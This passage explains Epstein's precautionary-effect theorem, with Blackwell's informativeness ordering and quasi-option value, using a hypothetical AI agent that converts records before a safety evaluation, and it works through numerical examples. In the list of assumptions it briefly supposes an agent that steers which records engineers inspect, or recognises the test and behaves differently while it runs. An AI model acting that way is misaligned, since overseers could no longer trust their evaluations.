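# Does anticipating a future safety evaluation make an AI agent more cautious now? Epstein's precautionary effect and its conditions

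## The question and the two-period model

In the economics of uncertainty, the precautionary effect occurs when an agent's best present action is lower, meaning that it does less of something hard to undo, because it expects a more informative signal before it acts again. For example, suppose a language model that maintains a company's servers can move customer records to a new storage format today, deleting the originals as it goes. Next week the company's engineers will finish evaluating whether the new format is safe or slowly corrupts data. The agent can convert all, some or none of the records now. After seeing the result, it can convert more, but it cannot recover the originals it has deleted.

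An agent that expects a safety evaluation has a reason to hold back now, because it can use the result only on records it has not yet converted. But if the agent will soon find out about any damage and can limit it, converting many records now is less risky than it would be with no evaluation coming. The economist Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) made the question precise by comparing two decision problems in which the agent has the same goals, options and probabilities for what could go wrong. The problems differ only in how informative the later signal is, which can range from no information to a full answer. The question is whether the best number of records to convert now falls as the signal becomes more informative.

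Environmental economists studied this question first. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of land that society can preserve or develop, where development is permanent and the benefits of each use become clear only with time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a French planning case, a highway around Paris whose route threatened public forests. Cost-benefit analysts used to replace an uncertain future benefit with its expected value and decide as though they would never learn more. Fisher (1997) counts himself among them in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the planner is indifferent to risk. The shortcut omits quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an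 irreversible commitment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) point out in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that are linear in the amount of development. Epstein studied choices of degree, such as how many records to convert.

### The model

De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, uses a compact notation for the problem. The agent first picks a present action a, a number; here it is the share of records converted today, so a higher a is the bolder action. It then observes a signal Y, the evaluation result. Next it picks a later action b from a set B(a), the options that remain after a. Its utility U(a, b, x) depends on both actions and on a state x that it does not know when it acts, in this case whether the format is safe. The agent solves

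max over a of E[ max over b in B(a) of E[ U(a, b, x) | Y ] ].

For each possible result Y, the agent averages utility over the states that remain possible and picks the best b. It then averages over the results it might see and picks the a with the highest average. Learning matters because the maximum over b is inside the average over results, so the agent can choose one b after a good result and another after a bad one. Without a signal, it would have to choose a single b.

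The present action enters the formula twice. It determines B(a), the set of later options, since deleting an original removes an option. It also enters U directly, because records converted today may suffer damage next month whatever the agent does in between. The irreversibility effect is the part of the precautionary effect that operates through B(a). The meaning of "precautionary effect" varies in the literature. De Lara uses the term for the whole fall in the present action, whereas Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, use it for what remains when the present action leaves the later options unchanged.

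Epstein describes three periods, with a last decision after the agent has learned x. Two periods are enough, because we can work out the best value of that decision in advance and include it in U.

### Why the later value function is convex

Most of the theory runs through one object. Let p stand for the agent's beliefs, that is, its probabilities for the states. The later value function J(a, p) is the highest expected utility the agent can still reach after present action a when its beliefs are p:

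J(a, p) = max over b in B(a) of the expected value of U(a, b, x) under p.

With two states, p is a single number, say the probability that the new format is unsafe, and one can plot J against it. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give a numerical example whose payoffs suit this case. Suppose the agent has converted half the records and has three later options. Finishing the conversion yields 3 if the new format is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Stopping yields 2 either way. Moving the remaining records to a third format yields 0 if the new format is safe and 2.5 if it is unsafe.

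| Probability p that the format is unsafe | Finish: 3(1 − p) | Stop: 2 | Third format: 2.5p | J, the highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Plotted against p, the expected utility of each option is a straight line, because it is an average of two payoffs with weights 1 − p and p. The line for "finish" slopes down, the line for "stop" is flat and the line for "third format" slopes up. J is the highest of the three lines at each p, so it falls until p reaches 1/3, stays level at 2 until p reaches 4/5, and then rises. J is bowl-shaped, or convex, which means that the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

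J has this shape whatever the payoffs. Let b be the best option at the belief halfway between any two beliefs. The expected utility of b is a straight line, so its value at the halfway belief, which equals J there, is the average of its values at the two ends. J is at least as high as the expected utility of b at each end, because J is the best the agent can do there. The average of J at the two ends is therefore at least as high as J at the halfway belief. Intuitively, an agent that will find out which of the two beliefs is right can choose a different option for each or the same option for both. The same argument works for any number of states and any set of options.

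### Bayes' rule and the value of information

A signal affects the agent only by changing p. The agent's prior is its set of probabilities before the signal, and its posterior is the set after it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observed result in that state, then rescaling the products to sum to one. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the evaluation is right 80 percent of the time, whether the format is safe or unsafe. A bad result then raises p to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and a good result lowers it to 0.2. Both results are equally likely, so the average posterior is 0.5, the same as the prior.

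For any signal, a Bayesian agent's average posterior belief equals its prior, so an expectation of bad news from the evaluation cannot explain its caution. If the agent expected its beliefs to move toward "unsafe", it would already have moved them.

Because J is convex and the posteriors average to the prior, the agent expects to do at least as well with the signal as without it. This expected gain is the value of information. In the example, J is 2 at the prior. After the 80 percent evaluation, J is 2 or 2.4, with an average of 2.2, so the evaluation is worth 0.2. A perfect evaluation is worth 0.75. An evaluation that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because it moves p to 0.6 or 0.4 and "stop" is the best option at both. De Lara and Gossner prove that, in general, information has value exactly when there is some chance that it will move beliefs far enough to make a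 currently optimal choice suboptimal.

These calculations hold the present action a fixed, so they don't yet show how anticipating the evaluation affects that action. The evaluation may be valuable after either a bold or a cautious start, and its effect on the choice between them depends on which start makes it more valuable.

### When one signal is better than another

To study the effect of better information, we need a definition of "better" that does not depend on who uses the information. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) supplied the standard one, building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. In terms of expected utility, one signal is more informative than another if every agent that maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever that agent's options and goals.

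That definition is hard to check because it covers every conceivable decision maker. Blackwell also gave an equivalent definition that concerns only the posteriors. Under it, one signal is more informative than another if it gives every convex function of the posterior at least as high an expected value. Such a signal serves every agent at least as well, because every agent's J is convex. Conversely, one can approximate any convex function as closely as one likes by the upper outline of finitely many straight lines. Each line is the expected utility of some option, so the outline is the J of an agent choosing among those options. A signal that serves every agent at least as well must therefore give every convex function at least as high an expected value.

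QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, gives a third way to see the ordering, using the 80 percent and 60 percent signals above. From a prior of 0.5, the better signal moves beliefs to 0.8 or 0.2 and the worse one to 0.6 or 0.4, with the same average. The worse signal can also be produced from the better one by reporting the opposite of the 80 percent result one time in three. Economists call this a garbling, and one signal is more informative than another exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. De Lara's definition is narrower, since he requires the poorer signal to be a function of the richer one, which allows merging results but not adding noise.

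Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked by informativeness. Suppose one evaluation flags every unsafe format but also half the safe ones, while a second flags no safe format but misses half the unsafe ones. With a prior of 0.5, the agent in the table expects 2.25 with the first and 2.125 with the second. Exchanging the payoffs 3 and 2.5 reverses the preference. So neither evaluation is more informative in Blackwell's sense, and the theory makes no general prediction about the effect of replacing one with the other. Any evaluation is at least as informative as none, however, so the comparison in the opening example is always legitimate.

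Blackwell's second form makes the question about present action tractable because it turns a comparison of signals into a check on curvature. Epstein's condition applies this kind of check to how J changes with a.

### Risk, information and penalties

An agent that becomes more careful before an evaluation may be responding to any of three things, and the theorem covers only one of them.

More risk means a wider spread of possible outcomes. Suppose the agent used to think that an unsafe format would corrupt a tenth of the records, and now thinks it will corrupt either none or a fifth, with equal chances. The average damage is the same, and the agent doesn't expect to learn any more than before. If its utility falls in proportion to the number of lost records, its choice doesn't change. If it dislikes risk, its choice may well change, but not because of anything it expects to learn.

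More information about a risk does not change the prior. Gollier and colleagues picture two economies that face an identical danger, in which "only the experts differ". Better information is easy to confuse with added risk because both involve a spread around an unchanged average, but a better signal spreads the posteriors, whereas added risk spreads the outcomes. Epstein shows that there is no general relationship between how earlier information and a smaller initial risk affect the present action, even though every risk-averse agent gains from both. The informational motive also does not require risk aversion. Fisher stresses that the option value in the land problem remains when one simply adds up benefits in money. For public policy, Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, similarly distinguishes prevention, which manages a danger under a fixed probability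 distribution, from precaution, which allows for knowledge that will improve.

A penalty is a loss that depends on the evaluation result itself. Suppose the engineers will shut the agent down if it has converted the records and the evaluation comes back bad, and the agent's goals make that a loss of k. The utility U(a, b, x) cannot include this loss, because the result Y is not one of its arguments. With a prior of 0.5 and the 80 percent evaluation, a bad result has probability one half, so conversion carries an expected penalty of k/2. If a coin toss replaced the evaluation, the expected penalty would still be k/2, although the agent would learn nothing from the toss. An agent that is cautious because of this incentive may be just what the engineers want, but its caution is not evidence of a precautionary effect.

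A model that reads "this format must pass a safety evaluation next week" may infer that the format is more dangerous than it had assumed, that it will soon know more about the format, and that somebody will hold it to account. Comparing the model's behavior with and without the message cannot show which inference changed its behavior. A cleaner test would keep the consequences and the rest of the wording fixed and vary only the stated accuracy of the evaluation.

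### What the theory assumes about the agent

Epstein assumes, for mathematical convenience, that the best present action is unique and that J is smooth and concave in a, so that setting a slope to zero identifies the optimum. His substantive assumptions concern the agent and its relation to the signal.

- The agent maximizes expected utility. The straight lines in the graph come from this assumption. If the agent gave small probabilities extra weight, the lines would bend, and J might no longer be convex.
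- It is Bayesian. An agent that overreacts to test results, or shrugs them off, ends up with beliefs that do not average to its prior, and Blackwell's ordering no longer guarantees that a better signal serves it better.
- It is forward-looking. When it picks a, it takes into account both the signal to come and what it will do in response. An agent that treats each decision as its last will choose the same a whatever evaluation the engineers have scheduled.
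- It cannot influence the signal. In Epstein's model information arrives by itself as time passes, and the agent neither pays for it nor alters it. This would fail if the agent could choose which records the engineers inspect, or if it recognized the test and behaved differently for its duration.
- It receives the signal and acts on it itself, with the same goals as before. The inner maximum in the formula is the agent's own later choice. If the result goes to the engineers and they decide what happens next, the agent gains flexibility from a cautious start only so far as the engineers use that flexibility as it would have done.

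## Actions that close off every later choice

Suppose the tool that converts the customer records can't convert only some of them. The agent can convert the whole archive today, deleting every original, or do nothing until next week. Converting today leaves it nothing to decide when the evaluation result arrives, whereas if it waits, it can still convert or refuse. In this extreme case, the common intuition about irreversible acts is right, because the prospect of a better evaluation can move the agent from converting to waiting but never from waiting to converting.

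### Epstein's argument

Epstein restricts the present action a and the later action b to the values 0 and 1. Here 1 means converting the archive and 0 means leaving it alone. Choosing a = 1 forces b = 1, while choosing a = 0 leaves b free. He proves that if waiting is best for an agent that expects a given signal, it is also best for an agent that expects a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense. The proof averages the later value function J(a, p) over the posteriors p that the agent might hold after the signal.

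1. With the poorer signal, the average of J(0, p) is at least as high as the average of J(1, p). This is just the assumption that waiting is best.
2. The average of J(0, p) is at least as high with the richer signal as with the poorer one. This follows from the definition of "more informative", under which no expected-utility maximizer does worse with the richer signal.
3. The average of J(1, p) is the same with both signals. Only one later option remains after a = 1, so J(1, p) is a single straight line in p. The average of a straight line depends only on the average posterior, which equals the prior whatever the signal.
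4. With the richer signal, therefore, the average of J(0, p) is still at least as high as the average of J(1, p), and waiting is still best.

As the signal improves, the value of acting now does not change and the value of waiting never falls, so the agent can switch at most once, from acting to waiting.

The argument holds for any utility function, whether the agent dislikes risk, seeks it or ignores it. It also holds however much utility the agent loses by delaying, because U(0, b, x) already includes that loss. Epstein calls this result "trivial to derive" and includes it mainly to put his harder cases in perspective. For less drastic actions he has to assume more, for instance that utility is a sum of separate terms for each period.

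### A numerical example

Suppose converting the archive today is worth 10 to the agent if the new format is safe and −20 if it is unsafe, and never converting is worth 0. The agent's prior probability that the format is unsafe is 0.3. Waiting a week multiplies the payoff from converting by 0.9, so converting next week is worth 9 if the format is safe and −18 if it is unsafe.

Converting today has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If no evaluation is coming, the agent will learn nothing new by next week. It would still convert then, but for an expected value of 0.9, so converting today is better.

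Now suppose the engineers' evaluation will be right 80 percent of the time, whether the format is safe or unsafe. An agent that waits will convert after a good result and refuse after a bad one. The format is safe and passes with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, in which case the agent gains 9. The format is unsafe but passes with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, in which case the agent loses 18. Otherwise the agent gets 0. Waiting is worth 0.56 × 9 − 0.06 × 18 = 3.96, almost four times as much as converting today.

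| Accuracy of the evaluation | Value of converting today | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 1 | 0.9 | Convert |
| 53 percent | 1 | 0.9 | Convert |
| 54 percent | 1 | 0.92 | Convert |
| 60 percent | 1 | 1.62 | Wait |
| 80 percent | 1 | 3.96 | Wait |
| 100 percent | 1 | 6.3 | Wait |

For an agent that follows the result, the value of waiting is 11.7q − 5.4, where q is the accuracy. This exceeds 1 when q is above about 0.547. The second column never changes, as step 3 of the proof requires.

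The 53 percent evaluation carries some information about the format but has no value to the agent. Converting has a positive expected value as long as the probability that the format is unsafe is below 1/3, and a bad result raises that probability only from 0.3 to about 0.326. The agent would therefore convert after either result, and its expected value would be 0.9, the same as with no evaluation. A bad result can change the decision only if the evaluation's accuracy is above 7/13, or about 0.538. Between 0.538 and 0.547, the evaluation would have some value to an agent that had waited, but less than the 0.1 it lost by waiting.

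We can also calculate what the 80 percent evaluation adds by looking only at the cases where it changes the agent's choice. Without the evaluation, an agent that waited would convert next week, but with it the agent refuses after a bad result. Refusing avoids a loss of 18 in 24 percent of cases and gives up a gain of 9 in 14 percent. The net benefit is 4.32 − 1.26 = 3.06, which is the difference between 3.96 and 0.9.

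### Quasi-option value

The figure of 3.06 is an example of quasi-option value, which environmental economists identified in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) begins with Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated probabilities as certainties.

Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) restates the land problem in simpler notation and shows why it reduces to an all-or-nothing choice. A planner may develop any share of the tract in each of two periods, but the benefits are proportional to the share, so if developing one hectare today is worthwhile, developing them all is too. The planner is then less likely to develop today if information is coming, by the same reasoning as in Epstein's proof. The 1974 comparison is between learning the truth and learning nothing, whereas Epstein's proof covers any two signals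 that Blackwell's ordering can rank.

Henry's result has the same form. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) varied how much information human subjects could expect and reported that their data strongly support Henry's prediction.

Quasi-option value is what information adds once the planner has already held back, and it is easily mistaken for the net advantage of waiting. The economist A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that it could be negative in the land problem. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land over developing it, which can be negative even though quasi-option value cannot. They describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, the charge that would lead a planner who ignores future information to make the right choice. In the archive example,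 an agent that overlooks the 80 percent evaluation compares 1 for converting with 0.9 for waiting, and converts. Subtracting a tax of 3.06 from the value of converting would make it wait. An agent that has already calculated 3.96 for waiting needs no correction, and adding 3.06 to that figure would count the evaluation twice.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the overall value of information. Quasi-option value is a conditional value, the gain from information to an agent that has waited, whether or not waiting was its best choice. The overall value is the difference between the agent's expected payoffs with and without the signal when it picks its best first action in each case. For the 80 percent evaluation, the conditional value is 3.06, but the overall value is 3.96 − 1 = 2.96, because an agent with no evaluation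 coming would have converted today. For the 54 percent evaluation, the conditional value is about 0.02 and the overall value is zero, since the agent converts today in either case. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) show that the conditional value is never smaller than the overall one in the all-or-nothing problem. Hanemann adds that some conclusions of this kind need changing when the planner can choose among many levels of development.

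Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an exact rule for using quasi-option value in a decision. The agent should act now only if the net present value of acting now, compared with never acting, exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Simple option value is what the agent gains from being able to act later even if it learns nothing. In the archive example, net present value is 1 and simple option value is 0.9, so waiting is better whenever quasi-option value is above 0.1. The 60 percent evaluation has a quasi-option value of 0.72, so if we left out simple option value, we would wrongly conclude that the agent should act now, because 0.72 is less than 1. With simple option value included, waiting is worth 1.62.

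Economists who study business investment use "option value" for another quantity. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define it as the value of being able to invest now or wait and learn, minus the value of a now-or-never choice. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares the two measures using Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory whose product will rise or fall in price next year. Building the factory now is worth 600. Waiting a year is worth 773 if the owner can see the new price before deciding, and 545 if not. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173, and the quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or 227 using unrounded figures. Waiting is better than building now whenever the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, but a positive quasi-option value doesn't guarantee this, as the 54 percent evaluation shows.

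### "Preserve option value" as a general argument

People often use this reasoning without calculating anything. It is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) applies it to choices such as giving the movement an explicitly political brand, and concludes that high uncertainty is often a reason to avoid or delay them. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (2023), a post on the movement's online forum, MichaelA accepts that such arguments often point to something important but finds that people oversimplify them. MichaelA often hears people argue that one should hold off on an irreversible action that will still be available later, even if it would be worth taking if this were the only chance.

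According to MichaelA, delay can be better only if the agent will be better informed later or the action will become more beneficial. In the archive example, the payoff from conversion shrinks with delay, so waiting can be better only if the evaluation will inform the agent. An agent gains nothing by waiting if it expects no evaluation, or expects one too weak to change its mind. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about public projects, that delay achieves nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

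The claim that the action "will still be available later" also needs checking. MichaelA notes that delaying an action often reduces its benefits and sometimes means losing the only chance to take it. If the tool's license expired tonight, waiting would be worth 0 even if a perfect evaluation were coming, and the agent should convert. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. An action's effects may fade once the agent stops sustaining them, or the agent may be able to undo some of them. The all-or-nothing proof assumes that neither is possible.

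Waiting is not always best, even when the action stays available and the evaluation is perfect. If the prior probability that the format is unsafe is 0.02 instead of 0.3, converting today is worth 9.4, while waiting for a perfect evaluation is worth 0.98 × 9 = 8.82. With these payoffs, the agent should convert at once whenever the probability is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who write, in a passage quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note, that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits" of an action, which one then weighs against its costs as usual.

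Epstein's proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on the payoffs and probabilities in each case. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) estimate the size for a partly hypothetical case based on the real discovery of a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico. Preserving its habitat might allow breeders to produce a cheaper corn crop. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 percent chance that preservation brings any future benefit and a 90 percent chance that development does. The expected future benefits are about $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. The quasi-option value is $0.33 billion, so development should go ahead today only if its current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would go ahead if the current benefits of development were greater by any amount.

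The proof also does not apply to acts that close off only some later options. If the agent could convert half the archive today, it would still have to decide about the other half next week, and the evaluation would help it decide. The later value function after the bold action would then no longer be a single straight line, so step 3 would fail. A better signal could raise the value of both starts, and the argument does not determine which would gain more.

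## Epstein's theorem for actions taken to a greater or lesser degree

Suppose the agent has a better tool that can convert any share of the archive. A better evaluation can then raise the value of both a bold start and a cautious one. In Theorem 1 of his 1980 paper, Epstein determines which gains more by looking at small changes in the present action.

Let a be the share of the archive that the agent converts today, and c the total share it has converted by the end of next week. Since the originals are gone, c cannot be smaller than a. Converting today frees storage space, which is worth 0.1 × a to the agent. After next week, the ideal total is 1 if the format is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and the agent loses half the squared distance between c and the ideal. If the agent gives "unsafe" a probability of p, its best choice is c = 1 − p. If p is 0.2, it wants 80 percent of the archive converted.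 If p is 0.8, it wants only 20 percent, but it cannot go below what it converted today.

The theorem concerns the slope of the later value function J(a, p) with respect to a, written Jₐ(a, p). This marginal later value is the rate at which the agent's best attainable expected utility changes when it converts slightly more today. In the example, converting slightly more always brings the storage benefit of 0.1 per unit. If the agent will want to convert more next week anyway, there is no other effect, because it has only done early what it would have done later. If it will wish it had converted less, the extra conversion takes it further from its preferred total, at a cost of a − (1 − p) per unit. So

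Jₐ(a, p) = 0.1 − max(0, a − (1 − p)).

For a fixed a, the graph of this function against p is level until p reaches 1 − a and then slopes down. It is concave, so a line segment between two points on the graph never passes above it. The best a is the one at which Jₐ averages zero over the beliefs the agent may hold after the evaluation. The results below use a prior of 0.5.

| Accuracy of the evaluation | Possible beliefs p after the result | Best share to convert today |
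|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0.5 | 60 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.4 or 0.6 | 60 percent |
| 70 percent | 0.3 or 0.7 | 50 percent |
| 80 percent | 0.2 or 0.8 | 40 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 or 1 | 20 percent |

### The theorem and its proof

Epstein assumes that the best action is unique and that the later value function is smooth and concave in a. Epstein also assumes that utility is concave and twice continuously differentiable in the two actions, that the state and the signal each take finitely many values, and that the best a lies strictly inside the permitted range. Let Y be a more informative signal than Y′, and let a* be the best present action with Y and a** the best present action with Y′.

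- If Jₐ(a*, p) is concave in p, then a* is no higher than a**, so better information lowers the present action or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₐ(a*, p) is convex in p, then a* is no lower than a**, so better information raises the present action or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₐ(a*, p) is neither, the direction depends on the signals.

The proof of the concave case takes four steps.

1. Since a* is the best action with Y and lies inside the range, the average of Jₐ(a*, p) over the posteriors from Y is zero.
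2. Blackwell's ordering implies that the less informative signal gives every concave function of the posterior at least as high an average. The average of Jₐ(a*, p) over the posteriors from Y′ is therefore zero or more.
3. So an agent that expects Y′ and is considering a* would gain, or at least not lose, from going slightly further.
4. Because J is concave in a, the agent's expected utility has a single peak, and if it is not falling at a*, the peak is at a* or above it. Hence a** is at least as high as a*.

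The convex case is the same with the inequalities reversed. In the archive example, a* is 0.4 for the 80 percent evaluation. At that point Jₐ is 0.1 after a good result and −0.1 after a bad one, which average to zero. If the engineers cancel the evaluation, the agent's belief stays at 0.5 and Jₐ at the same point is 0.1, so the agent converts more.

The result depends on how the value of information changes as the action grows, which in turn depends on the curvature of Jₐ. The proof never uses the fact that J is convex in beliefs.

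Some assumptions are easy to relax. Epstein shows that the direction of the change is the same if the best action lies at the edge of the permitted range, and that the change is strict if Jₐ is strictly curved and the two signals lead to different posteriors. He assumed finitely many states and results because he knew of no proof for continuous variables of the form of Blackwell's ordering used in step 2. However, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) had already removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes from a related result. De Lara later extended the argument to more general sets, using a version of the condition that needs no derivatives. The concavity of J in a matters more. It holds when utility is strictly concave in the two actions together and any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. An all-or-nothing choice fails the second requirement, so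 Epstein proved that case separately.

### When the marginal later value is neither concave nor convex

When the curvature is mixed, a report less informative than Y can move the action in either direction. Suppose that Jₐ(a*, p) bends upward over one range of beliefs and downward over another, and that Y has two possible results in each range. If the engineers report the two results in the upward-bending range as one, the agent's belief after that report lies between the two beliefs it would otherwise have held, and the average of Jₐ falls below zero. The agent then does less today than it would with the full report. If the engineers instead merge the two results in the downward-bending range, the average rises above zero and the agent does more.

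This clause also resolves an apparent disagreement about how strong the theorem is. Narain and colleagues stress that the curvature condition is sufficient but not necessary, while Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, restate the theorem with "if and only if". For one prior and one pair of signals, the action may well fall even though the curvature is mixed. But a guarantee that covers every prior and every pair of signals requires the condition.

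Such guarantees are rare. Salanié and Treich prove that for all but a special class of utility functions, better information raises the present action in some cases and lowers it in others. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. So for most problems, one has to calculate the effect of a particular evaluation.

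### Highways and farms

In Epstein's first application to graded actions, a planner has one unit of farmland. The planner can pave any part of it now and more in the next period, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Farms and highways yield benefits in each period, and the later benefits are uncertain. Caution here means leaving more land unpaved, and the theorem shows, as expected, that the planner does this when a better signal is coming.

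Epstein takes the amount of farmland left as the present action, so a higher action is more cautious. If the planner will pave more land next period anyway, one more hectare of farmland has no later value, because the planner will pave it too. If the planner will wish there were more farmland, the extra hectare is worth its expected marginal benefit, which is linear in beliefs. The marginal later value is the larger of zero and this linear function, so it is convex, and the amount of farmland left rises with better information. If we measure the paved share instead, the signs flip and the function is concave, as in the archive example, which is the same problem with records in place of land.

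The whole effect comes from the constraint. If the planner could turn highways back into farms at no cost, today's paving would not affect next period's benefits, so the signal would not affect how much the planner paves today. In this problem, the precautionary effect and the irreversibility effect are therefore the same.

Whether the constraint is absolute also matters. Salanié and Treich replace it with adjustment costs that rise smoothly, and find that the irreversibility effect usually no longer holds in general. In their version of Arrow and Fisher's land problem, the direction of the effect depends on the third derivatives of the cost function. Suppose the archive agent can restore originals from a backup, and any increase or decrease in the converted share next week costs half the squared change. Jₐ is then 0.1 + (1 − p − a)/2, a straight line in p, so the agent converts 70 percent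 today whatever evaluation it expects. If only restoring is costly and further conversion is free, Jₐ bends downward again, and the agent converts 70 percent with no evaluation and 60 percent with the 80 percent evaluation. The effect can therefore persist when actions are partly reversible, though it can disappear when changes in both directions are costly.

### Which evaluation results affect present conduct

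In the table above, an evaluation that is right 60 percent of the time has no effect on the share converted today. This is because the marginal later value in Epstein's farmland problem consists of two straight pieces, one for beliefs at which the constraint binds (the planner would like more farmland than is left) and one for beliefs at which it does not. If two results lead to beliefs on the same piece, merging them into a single message does not change the average marginal later value, so the best present action stays the same. Merging changes that action only if the constraint would bind after one result but not after the other, and the planner then paves strictly more today.

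For the archive agent, the line separates results that will make it want to convert more from results that will make it wish it had converted less. With the 80 percent evaluation, it converts 40 percent today. Suppose the engineers now grade the passes, so that p is 0.1 after a clear pass and 0.3 after a marginal one, with equal chances. The grades are useful to the agent, which will bring the total to 90 percent after a clear pass and 70 percent after a marginal one. But it will want to convert more in both cases, so it still converts 40 percent today. Grading the failures doesn't change today's amount either if p is 0.7 after a mild failure and 0.9 after a severe one. The agent would then prefer a total of 30 or 10 percent, and in both cases it has already converted too much.

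A different follow-up test does change how much the agent converts today. Suppose the engineers retest every format that fails and find that three-fifths of them are certainly unsafe, while p returns to 0.5 for the rest. When p returns to 0.5, the agent wants half the archive converted, more than the 40 percent it has already done. The retest therefore separates failures that would leave the agent stuck with too much conversion from failures that would not, and the share it converts today falls to one third.

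An evaluation can become more informative, and more valuable to the agent, without making the agent more cautious beforehand. If an experimenter told an agent to expect a detailed score instead of a pass or fail and saw no change in its behavior, that would not show that the agent ignores future information. The experimenter would first have to check whether the extra detail could change the agent's judgment of whether it had gone too far. This check applies only to problems where the marginal later value has straight pieces. Where it curves everywhere, any loss of information that changes the posteriors also changes the action.

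### Ordering capital early or late

Epstein's second problem has the same mathematical structure. A producer needs equipment for the third period and can order it in the first period or, at a higher price, in the second, but cannot cancel an order. Before the second order, it learns more about the prices of its output and of labor. Caution here means ordering less in the first period.

Suppose one more machine costs 8 now and 10 later. It will earn 13 if output prices turn out high and 4 if they turn out low, with equal chances. If the producer will learn nothing before the second order, the machine has an expected value of 8.5, so the producer should order it now. If the producer will learn whether prices are high or low before the second order, ordering early is worth less. When prices are high, an early order saves only the 10 the producer would have paid later. When prices are low, the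 machine earns 4. The average is 7, which is less than the 8 the machine costs now, so the producer should wait.

In general, the marginal later value of an early machine is the lower of the late price and the machine's expected earnings. Both are linear in beliefs, so the lower of the two is concave. The early order therefore shrinks as the signal improves, even though late machines cost more.

### Consumption and saving

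In the third problem, a consumer divides wealth among three periods. Savings from the first period earn a sure return, and savings from the second earn a random return Z. Before choosing its second-period savings, the consumer sees a signal about Z. Consumption is irreversible because spent wealth is unavailable later, so caution means saving more in the first period. Epstein shows that a better signal can lower these savings as well as raise them, whereas in the farmland problem it raised the amount of farmland left.

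A consumer who expects better information has a reason to save more, because wealth carried into the second period is more useful when they will know better how much of it to invest. But the information also makes them better off in the later periods for any given amount of savings, so they can worry less about those periods and spend more today. A referee suggested to Epstein that these are the substitution and income effects from ordinary price theory.

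The balance depends on relative risk aversion, a number α that measures how strongly the consumer dislikes gambles over a given percentage of its wealth. Epstein assumes that α is the same at every level of wealth. The marginal later value of savings is then proportional to (1 + m^(1/α))^α, where m is the discounted expected value of Z^(1−α). This expression is convex in m when α is below 1 and concave when α is above 1. The same is true in beliefs, because m is an expected value and therefore linear in them. At α = 1, Z^(1−α) is 1 whatever the return, so beliefs have no effect.

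For example, suppose the consumer does not discount the future, first-period savings keep their value, and second-period savings are equally likely to quadruple or lose three-quarters of their value. The consumer then saves the following shares of its wealth in the first period.

| Relative risk aversion α | No signal about the return | Return known before second-period choice | Effect of information |
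|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 percent | 73.8 percent | More saving |
| 1 | 66.7 percent | 66.7 percent | None |
| 2 | 71.1 percent | 70.3 percent | Less saving |

The consumer with α = 2 dislikes risk more than the other two do, yet it becomes less cautious because it expects to learn. In this model α measures risk aversion, but its inverse, 1/α, is also the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the consumer shifts consumption from one period to another. A consumer with a high α wants to keep its consumption even, so today it spends some of the gain it expects from information. The result therefore doesn't show that risk aversion weakens the precautionary effect.

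The referee conjectured that the elasticity of substitution alone determines how learning affects savings. Narain and colleagues tested this numerically with more general preferences, in which risk aversion and substitution can vary separately. In their simulations, savings never fell with learning when the elasticity was above 1, whatever the degree of risk aversion. When it was below 1, savings could fall whether risk aversion was high or low. This suggests that substitution is the cause, though the simulations compare only perfect information with none.

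### A firm's demand for capital

In the fourth problem, a firm orders capital in the first period, hires labor in the second and learns the price of its output in the third. Before hiring, it sees a signal about the price. It can't change its capital stock later, so the order is irreversible, but ordering more capital does not rule out any choice of labor.

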